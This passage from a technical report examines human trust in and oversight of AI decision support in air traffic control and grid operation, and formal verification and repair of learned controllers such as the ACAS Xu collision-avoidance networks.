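Procter and colleagues conclude that seeing how an agent makes decisions is essential for trust but doesn't guarantee it. The controllers also wanted the agents' actions to make sense in live traffic and meet their professional standards, and they often judged that the agents fell short. One said that after an agent fails to carry out an early plan for a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". So transparency sometimes reduced trust, which is a good result if the agent was controlling badly.

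### How controllers learn a tool's weak spots

Air traffic controllers already work with imperfect software. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers. One controller said that when a tool warned of a possible conflict involving an aircraft due to climb, the warning was false at least half the time. Another said that a tool was right about 90% of the time and that they had learned from experience where to be careful. Controllers also learn about these weak spots from colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful even if it is not perfectly reliable, as long as its users know when to doubt it.

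Trust between colleagues develops similarly. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers take more shortcuts with colleagues whose style they know well. They are more formal and cautious with newcomers, and rely on the training and tests that newcomers have passed.

A learned agent could make this harder. Retraining may change where it fails and make a controller's experience of the old version misleading. People also can't learn from rare failures that neither they nor their colleagues have seen.

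In the European project MAHALO, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli tested an AI assistant with 34 air traffic controllers. According to Linköping University, the project built one model that imitated controllers' preferred solutions and another that used reinforcement learning to find optimised ones. Whether the advice matched a controller's own style affected how well the controller resolved conflicts and whether they accepted the advice.

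Familiar advice is not necessarily safer. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another account of the project, calls an assistant "stupid AI" when it does something strange for no visible reason. The agent at Yokkaichi would have fitted that description when it prompted worried telephone calls, yet all of its product met the specification.

Other explanations of RL for air traffic control haven't been shown to controllers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They measured how strongly its estimate of future reward responded to each input. Near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the largest effect, which they interpret as attention to safety. But the zone was always in the same place, so the agent had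 no chance to learn what to do if it moved. A controller who relied on these measurements could wrongly assume that the agent would avoid the zone wherever it was, just as someone could wrongly assume that the CoinRun agent was looking for the coin.

### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to suggest ways of preventing overloads by switching connections at substations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations and is not an RL agent. It calculates the power flows for every permitted configuration at each time of day, both with the grid intact and with one component out of service. It then searches for good sequences of configurations, each a strategy for the whole day.

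Operators want low line loadings but also few switching actions, so no single strategy is best. The tool therefore repeats the search with different weights on these aims, groups similar strategies, and keeps 20 to 30 distinct ones. Operators can compare the effects of these strategies in a table and then look up the loading of each line or the position of each switch. Even simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

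In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight of its users, who are senior operators. All eight completed 11 small tasks, though four needed some help. Task success averaged 90 out of 100, but trust averaged only 69.2. Three operators also rated usability, at 91.7 on average, and reported almost no workload. Two of those three had been chosen because they did very well on the tasks, so their ratings may be too favorable.

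Testing every user is a strength of the evaluation, and the results show that these eight people could navigate the tool. They don't show whether the operators would notice a bad strategy, because none of the test cases included one. The evaluation also couldn't test whether offering several options discourages blind acceptance, as the designers hope.

### Faster responses, less awareness

An experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant found that AI support can help people act while leaving them less aware of the plant. For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) recruited 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. All of them handled the same three equipment faults, one group with on-screen procedures alone and the other with AI recommendations as well.

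The AI had two parts. The main one was a probabilistic network, based largely on the plant's physics, that predicted the next ten minutes and recommended the action with the lowest expected cost. When that action was a range of settings, an RL agent picked a precise value. In one case the network recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the agent picked 5.6. If the agent's value fell outside the range, the system discarded it and showed only the range.

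With AI support, the average time to the first correct action fell by 61% for the first fault and 76% for the second. It fell by 38% for the third, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the gain may come from earlier warnings. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which describes the same simulator, says the AI panel gave the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm.

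The researchers tested participants' awareness by interrupting them during each fault with questions about the plant's present and future state. The group with AI support scored significantly lower. But when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the groups didn't differ significantly. People may therefore lose track of a plant without realising it, which would make their confidence a poor warning sign.

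Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who followed the ordinary procedures were slower but learned more about the situation. They also say that AI support reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with AI support reported less frustration, but overall workload scores hardly differed.

This short experiment measured students' awareness, not their skill, and it can't show what happens to experienced operators over several years. Procter and Rouncefield cite warnings that controllers who only supervise an agent could lose their skills, and they note that UK controllers must already work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. However, neither they nor the other studies in this section measured whether controllers or operators lost skills.

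### Trust and justified reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how they feel about a system. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting or rejecting the system's advice. It is justified if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and conclude that trust ratings don't show whether reliance is justified. Even the link between trust and reliance can be weak. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on a system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

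To measure justified reliance, researchers ask people to decide once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions of two common measures:

RAIR = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first decisions followed by right advice)

RSR = (right first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first decisions followed by wrong advice)

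RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Suppose someone makes five wrong decisions at first, then receives right advice on all five and corrects three, giving a RAIR of 3/5, or 0.6. If they also make four right decisions at first, then receive wrong advice on all four and keep only one, their RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

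In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) used both measures to study alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Their 57 participants had experience with AI, but the researchers didn't recruit them as drone operators. Each participant checked 20 AI verdicts, 14 right and six wrong. One group saw no explanations, a second could use a dashboard with SHAP scores and other explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same information.

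| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but a participant who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 70%. People with a dashboard scored only slightly higher, and people with a chatbot scored about 70%. When the AI disagreed with a correct first decision, the chatbot group kept that decision only 11% of the time. Average trust ratings were 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, so they did not reflect the difference between the two displays.

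If every decision was simply to accept or reject a verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted 13.0 and 4.2, and people with the chatbot accepted 13.0 and 4.8. So the explanations seem to have raised accuracy by leading people to accept more good advice, without helping them reject bad advice. RSR fell in the dashboard group even though that group accepted no more wrong verdicts overall, perhaps because the groups' first decisions differed.

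*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raees and Papangelis also list scores for individual inputs among the explanations that had no effect on justified reliance. But 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed tested people without expertise in the task. The controllers who spotted Hawk's excessive caution knew how to do the job themselves, so they may be better at rejecting bad advice than a typical participant.

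### An examination for agents

Experts can find faults that haven't yet caused any harm. NATS instructors assessed the agents Hawk and Falcon much as they assess trainees, in three 30-minute simulated exercises. Carvell and colleagues report that both agents failed on safety in January 2025, and that a revised Hawk failed on safety again in August, although it passed on controlling, planning and coordination.

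No two aircraft came too close in any of Falcon's exercises, and the assessor noted that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. The agents failed because instructors also require clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if a pilot reacted slowly or the controller gave no further instructions. For example, a controller can clear a climbing aircraft only to a height 1,000 feet below another aircraft, instead of expecting it to pass behind. The assessor counted six occasions on which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, as well as one unsafe clearance.

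These judgements were fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and others by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and it was about as high for agents as for trainees.

The instructors' comments are much more informative than the absence of collisions. By the 3/n rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the agent probably causes fewer than two an hour. The comments gave Hawk's designers specific faults to correct, and the revised version planned further ahead. Even a perfect result would cover only three exercises in a fictional sector, so it would be good evidence that the agent uses sound technique there but weak evidence of how it would handle a rare combination of weather, traffic and equipment faults.

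### Is there time to review an explanation?

Government guidance often calls for human oversight, but a person can't oversee an agent's decisions without time to understand them. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute. If they start 60 miles apart, they will be less than 5 miles apart in under four minutes. In that time, a controller has to read the display, judge the agent's plan, choose another if necessary and leave the pilots time to turn. The controller may be able to check a few highlighted aircraft that quickly, but perhaps not Falcon's full set of plans.

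Slower processes can also produce too many decisions to review. Suppose that reading an explanation takes 30 seconds. The two valves at Yokkaichi needed adjusting about 96 times a day, so reviewing every adjustment would take about 48 minutes. The compressed-air agent makes 17,280 decisions a day, which would take 144 hours to review. A person could check a sample or watch for unusual pressures, but couldn't approve each command.

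Some methods that help people rely on advice only when it is justified also slow them down. Raees and Papangelis report good results from cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept advice. A grid operator planning for tomorrow has more time for this than a controller with two aircraft converging.

TenneT's operators have more time because they plan the next day's grid the evening before, and they can wait an hour for suggestions. Even so, Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of strategies every day could overwhelm operators, who must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar strategy before using it. The first version in use therefore offers a fixed shortlist, which the team updates about once a month after discussing new strategies with the operators. The tool recalculates the power flows for each strategy every day, so operators can study a strategy well in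 advance and still see whether it would overload a line the next day.

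## What was proved about collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

Collision-avoidance systems leave even less time for human review than air traffic control. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, activates when another aircraft comes within ten nautical miles. Two fast aircraft flying head-on can close that distance in about 25 seconds, so researchers have tried to prove in advance that the commands are right. An early neural-network version of ACAS Xu became one of their most popular test cases.

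### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous command. It outputs one of five commands. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary, and the other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees a second) and strong turns (3 degrees a second) to the left or right.

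Engineers first computed these commands as a large table. They modeled how encounters develop, counting both collisions and unnecessary alerts against a command, and calculated the best command for each entry. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. Engineers then trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and these fit into less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

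Like the decision tree for the power grid, the networks therefore learned by imitation rather than by trial and error, but they imitated a table derived from a reward model. A verification program works on a finished network regardless of how its weights were set, so the same methods also apply to a policy trained by RL.

Each network covers one of five possible previous commands and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height. It takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and computes a score for each command. The system chooses the command with the lowest score.

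A program can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces commands for all the states between the entries. Katz and colleagues therefore considered the earlier tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient.

### A proof on a tiny network

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies the function relu(z) = max(0, z) to the sum. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum unchanged. If the sum is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero.

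Take an invented network with two such units and two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first relu lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both relus to equal 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both 1 and 0.

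Splitting the problem into two cases removes the contradiction:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second relu is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ is larger, the first relu is 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so y never exceeds 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each relu with its line gives

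y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines, unlike the intervals, preserve each term's dependence on the inputs, so the inputs cancel out. This method is called linear bound propagation. The best current tools calculate these bounds first, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and recalculate them for each part.

If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.9, the search could have ended with a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once.

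### Why the cases multiply

A network with n relus has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 relus, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Many of these can never occur, and fixing one unit as active or inactive may determine the state of several others, as it did in the tiny network. But a verification program has to compute which combinations are impossible and which units are determined by others.

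Katz and colleagues proved that a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. Their proof turns a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are either true (1) or false (0), and a list of conditions. Each condition names three statements, such as "a is true" or "b is false", and at least one of them must hold. A single relu can check a condition:

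result = 1 − relu(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each q is 1 if its statement holds and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if at least one statement holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results of all n conditions, so the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra relus keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A program that can tell whether the sum can reach n can therefore solve the puzzle.

Network verification is therefore NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Those problems include many in scheduling and routing, and no known method solves all of them quickly. A counterexample to a property can also be checked quickly, so searching for one is itself one of those problems, which makes the search NP-complete.

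NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a proof about a particular controller can still be quick. The latest annual competition for verification tools included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But an engineer can't count on a proof finishing in time, and a method that works for one controller may fail for a slightly larger one.

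### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex that searches for counterexamples to a property of a network. It combines the network's equations with the negation of the property and looks for numbers that satisfy both. If it shows that no such numbers exist, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations with bounds on the variables. It represents each relu by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the relu function while it corrects other violations. It splits a relu into an active and an inactive case only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, and after it had split about 10% of the relus, these bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

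Earlier specialised tools could handle only one layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours for each question. The best solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

Reluplex then checked ten more realistic properties. The table shows the number of networks on which each property held, the number on which it failed, and the number on which Reluplex ran out of time. The hours are totals for the finished checks.

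| Property | Held | Failed | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
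| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another network: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

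Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The finished checks took about ten days of computing in total.

A network can fail a property without being faulty. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous command, even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than it needed to be. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, since the network's command differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

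The successful proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. Both aircraft must be flying at more than 950 feet a second. These conditions cover about one part in 40 million of a network's input range. At such speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. Katz and colleagues therefore proved that the networks command a turn in the last second before a collision, when no turn could prevent it, but not that they command one early enough.

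Larger input regions are much harder to check. Property 7 covers the whole input range of its network, and Reluplex couldn't finish checking it. Katz and colleagues also tested whether a network's command stays the same when every input changes by at most a small amount δ. For one starting state, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but about four hours with δ = 0.1.

### Collisions that the proofs didn't rule out

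All ten properties concern a single step, so a system could satisfy them all and still let aircraft collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop, in which each command moves the aircraft and changes the next inputs. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately and exactly as commanded, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same height.

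The researchers first rounded the positions, speeds and headings so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Their program then worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of colliding states, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept the states in which the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, where encounters begin. A chain of states back to that distance was a possible route to a collision, so the researchers replayed it without rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

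The program usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. Another case is more worrying because the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

In another case, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The intruder was then passing directly behind the aircraft, so the angle to it, which is one of the network's inputs, jumped from −180 to +180 degrees even though its position had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. The definition of property 3 has a gap at the same kind of jump, because it covers headings from 3.10 radians up to π but not the almost identical headings just above −π.

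Random testing would have missed many of these collisions. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal height and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. They ran another 100 batches in which the aircraft started at different heights and reached the same height during the encounter. These averaged only 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches contained none. In every collision from those batches, the aircraft using ACAS Xu was flying at 343 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

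These results don't show that aircraft would be safer without the system. Designers usually compare the number of near misses in simulations with and without it, and ACAS Xu may do well by that measure. Some of the collisions between a slow aircraft and a fast one may also be hard for any controller to avoid. But the aircraft that turned back into the intruder's path would have been safer without the command, and an average can hide such cases. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear whether the original table has the same faults.

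Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never allows a collision if the aircraft using ACAS Xu flies within a narrower range of speeds, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof applies only if the aircraft's computer also rounds the inputs before they reach the networks. The program also checks for collisions only once per second of flight, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet a second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to cover the time in between.

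### When the computer rounds

Most proofs about neural networks treat every number as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. An invented network shows how rounding can invalidate a proof:

y = relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, for x between 0.9 and 1

In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so y is always at least 0.9. But the 32-bit format has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, subtracts 16,777,216, and gets 0 for every x in the range. Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, so their rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when an output is very close to its limit.

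The verification program can itself make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks make the results more trustworthy but don't guarantee them. Bak and Tran also warn that rounding can make verification tools unsound, meaning they may report a proof of something false.

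The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, because one was checking the exact property and the other the relaxed one. A counterexample is now fully recognised only if a fixed version of the reference software reproduces it without tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

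An operator can reduce this risk by asking for a proof with a margin. For example, if a valve must never open beyond 20%, the engineer could try to prove that the command never exceeds 19.9%. This works if someone has shown that rounding errors in the plant's computer stay below 0.1 percentage points.

### What verification tools could do by 2026

Researchers have improved greatly on Reluplex. Its direct successor is Marabou, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But the best tools in the 2026 competition rely on linear bound propagation and splitting, and run on graphics processors.

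The competition included all ten ACAS Xu properties, the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Three tools resolved every case within the limit of 116 seconds, including the property 7 case that Reluplex couldn't finish. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of the three tools, PyRAT, completed dozens of the proofs in one to three seconds each. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

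The competition has also grown. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), while the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the 2026 competition. The table compares it with PyRAT, which came third, on five sets of questions.

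| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| Power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 99% | 58% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 35% |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83% |

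The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. The network's structure and the size of the region to be checked both matter. Some questions about the large classifier allow only one pixel to change.

The power-flow networks are the closest to infrastructure control. They predict how much each generator should produce for a given demand. The test checks whether the predictions can break limits on lines, generators or voltages by more than a set tolerance when demand varies around a known case. As its designers acknowledge, the variations don't exactly follow physical laws. The results still suggest that one-step proofs about grid networks of moderate size are feasible, at least for small changes in demand.

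### Can the verifier be wrong?

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and the lower-ranked NeuralSAT gave 94.

False proofs are especially hard to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called SobolBox tests many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its author acknowledges that this is not a proof, but SobolBox reported that 115 ACAS Xu properties held, and the organisers found no errors among those answers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, far more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample, but this doesn't establish that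 all 200 proofs are correct.

AI now writes some of the verification software. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It answered 92% of the questions in the main part of the competition without a recorded error, but an operator would still want an independent check before relying on its proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, an operator could at least require two unrelated tools to agree.

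### From aircraft to plant controllers

Most of these advances concern single decisions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude that one-step methods are the most mature. They compared tools on ACAS Xu and on policies for simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the simulated tasks, bound propagation scaled much better than exact solvers as the number of questions grew. Closed-loop methods have no standard set of test problems.

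Newer methods can also map the states in which a policy breaks a rule, which would help an engineer decide where to retrain it or add a safeguard. An exact map is even harder to calculate than a yes-or-no answer. For one collision-avoidance network, the exact calculation took 6,352 seconds, while a method that allows a small error found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. The approximate map helps find faults, but it can't show that the rest of the range is safe.

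Like ACAS Xu, many plant controllers have few inputs, so one-step proofs about them may be practical. Checking that a compressor command never drops when the pressure falls, for example, means comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's new standard format can express. The competition's 2026 edition included 50 questions about whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output always moves in the expected direction when an input changes. The property failed in all 50 cases. The organisers haven't yet published a description of these questions, so it is unclear whether the failures matter for safety.

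The compressed-air agent would be harder to check because it remembers earlier inputs. Marzari and colleagues explain that a verification tool would need to be told which memory contents can actually arise. If the check includes contents that cannot arise, it may report a violation that could never happen in the factory. If an engineer limits the check to contents seen in simulation, the proof may leave out the unusual sequence of events that worries the operator most.

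## Repairing a learned controller so that its whole loop can be proved safe

The ACAS Xu networks passed most of their one-step checks, but Bak and Tran found encounters in which a series of commands led to a collision. Ruling out such failures requires a proof about the controller and the system it controls together. When that proof fails, engineers need to fix the controller, but retraining may remove one fault while adding another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to work out which actions have to change.

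### How a proof can cover every future step

Suppose a neural network controls the level in a water tank. The error x is the distance between the level and its target, and the network answers it with a correction u. Inflow and outflow also vary unpredictably, which adds a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction:

next x = x + u + w

Suppose a verification tool has proved that u always lies between −0.6x and −0.4x when x is positive, and that the mirror image holds when x is negative. This is a one-step property of the network. It means that at most 60% of the error remains after each correction, so

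|next x| ≤ 0.6 · |x| + 0.1.

If |x| is at most 0.25, the next error is at most 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 in size. So once the error is between −0.25 and 0.25, it never leaves that range, which engineers call an invariant set. Checking this one step covers all later ones and doesn't require knowing how the network calculates u.

Reachability analysis gets to similar conclusions by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to from given starting states. Suppose the tank overflows at an error of 0.3, and the error starts between −0.29 and 0.29. After one step, the error is between −0.274 and 0.274. This new range lies inside the old one, so later steps can't leave the old range either, and the analysis can stop.

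Two kinds of function can also serve as proofs. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, often resembling energy, that keeps falling until the system is at or near its target. In the tank, |x| works because it falls at every step while it is above 0.25. A barrier function is positive in safe states and must stay positive. Here 0.3 − |x| works because an error below 0.3 leads to an error below 0.28. Finding either function for a complicated plant can be very hard, but checking one still requires looking only one step ahead.

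### Nine controllers, eight failed proofs

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into boxes, called policy cells, and take the same action throughout each cell. In a decision tree, each leaf is one of these cells. Kresse and colleagues used a differentiable weightless controller, which engineers train like a neural network but can run as a logic circuit made of small lookup tables. The proof applies to exactly what the circuit computes, so the controller doesn't introduce the rounding errors that complicate proofs about ordinary networks.

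They trained nine of these controllers with RL on three simulated tasks. Five drove a car approaching another car that moved at constant speed. Three docked a spacecraft under a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from the dock to 0.2 at the dock. One steered a car past two obstacles.

Only one docking controller passed verification as trained. The cruise controllers collided in 12 to 33% of test runs, which their reward helps explain. It gave up to 10 points a step for leaving the speed alone and deducted 2,000 for a collision, so 200 steps of leaving the speed alone could earn enough to offset a crash. Another docking controller broke the speed limit in about 24% of runs. The last docking controller and the steering controller had no failures in 1,000 runs but still couldn't be certified.

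The certificate for the docking controller that passed covers only starts within one square region near the dock. When Kresse and colleagues started the same controller from a circle 130 metres around the dock, it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs.

### Computing where the system can go

ReachECO moves boxes of possible states forward one decision at a time, much as König and colleagues did with decision trees. It also calculates a box for all the moments between two decisions, moments that Bak and Tran's once-a-second check left out. To keep the number of boxes manageable, it merges those that fall in the same policy cell.

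These boxes are always somewhat too large, because no program can calculate exact reachable sets for every system of this kind. If no box contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe. If one does, the system may be unsafe, or the box may include unsafe states that the system never reaches.

### From a failed proof to a repair

A collision often becomes unavoidable before it happens. In the cruise-control model, the controller decides every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared. A car closing at v metres per second needs at least v²/200 metres to avoid a crash, which is 8 metres at 40 metres per second.

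Suppose the gap is 9 metres, the closing speed is 40, and the controller does nothing. At the next decision the gap is 5 metres, and even full braking can no longer prevent a collision. States like this, where the cars haven't touched but no action can keep them apart, form the losing set. The repair therefore has to change the action one step earlier, at 9 metres. With full braking there, the next gap is 5.5 metres and the closing speed is 30. Full braking from that speed needs only 4.5 metres to avoid a collision.

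ReachECO can determine this given only that a gap of zero is unsafe. When a box can lead to an unsafe state, the program tries other actions from that box. If none of them works, it goes back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.

Each successful search produces a constraint, which lists the acceptable actions in the cells along the way. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferably close to the original. If no such set of actions exists, the program searches further back. After each repair it recalculates the reachable sets, because the new actions may lead to different states. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model, though it may end without an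 answer.

All nine controllers passed in the end.

| Task | State variables | Certified before repair | Certified after | What the repair changed | Time per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Commands in about 13% of states | 19 seconds on average |
| Docking | 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 to 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering past obstacles | 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

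The largest docking repair affected less than 0.001% of the cells. In cruise control, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the repaired controllers no longer crashed.

Retraining was a much worse way to repair the cruise controllers. Two retraining methods led to a certificate, but only when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing set, and these methods changed the commands in 48% and 97% of states. ReachECO changed them in 8% of states when given the same information. A third retraining method, given only the information that collisions were unsafe, never produced a controller that avoided all collisions in tests.

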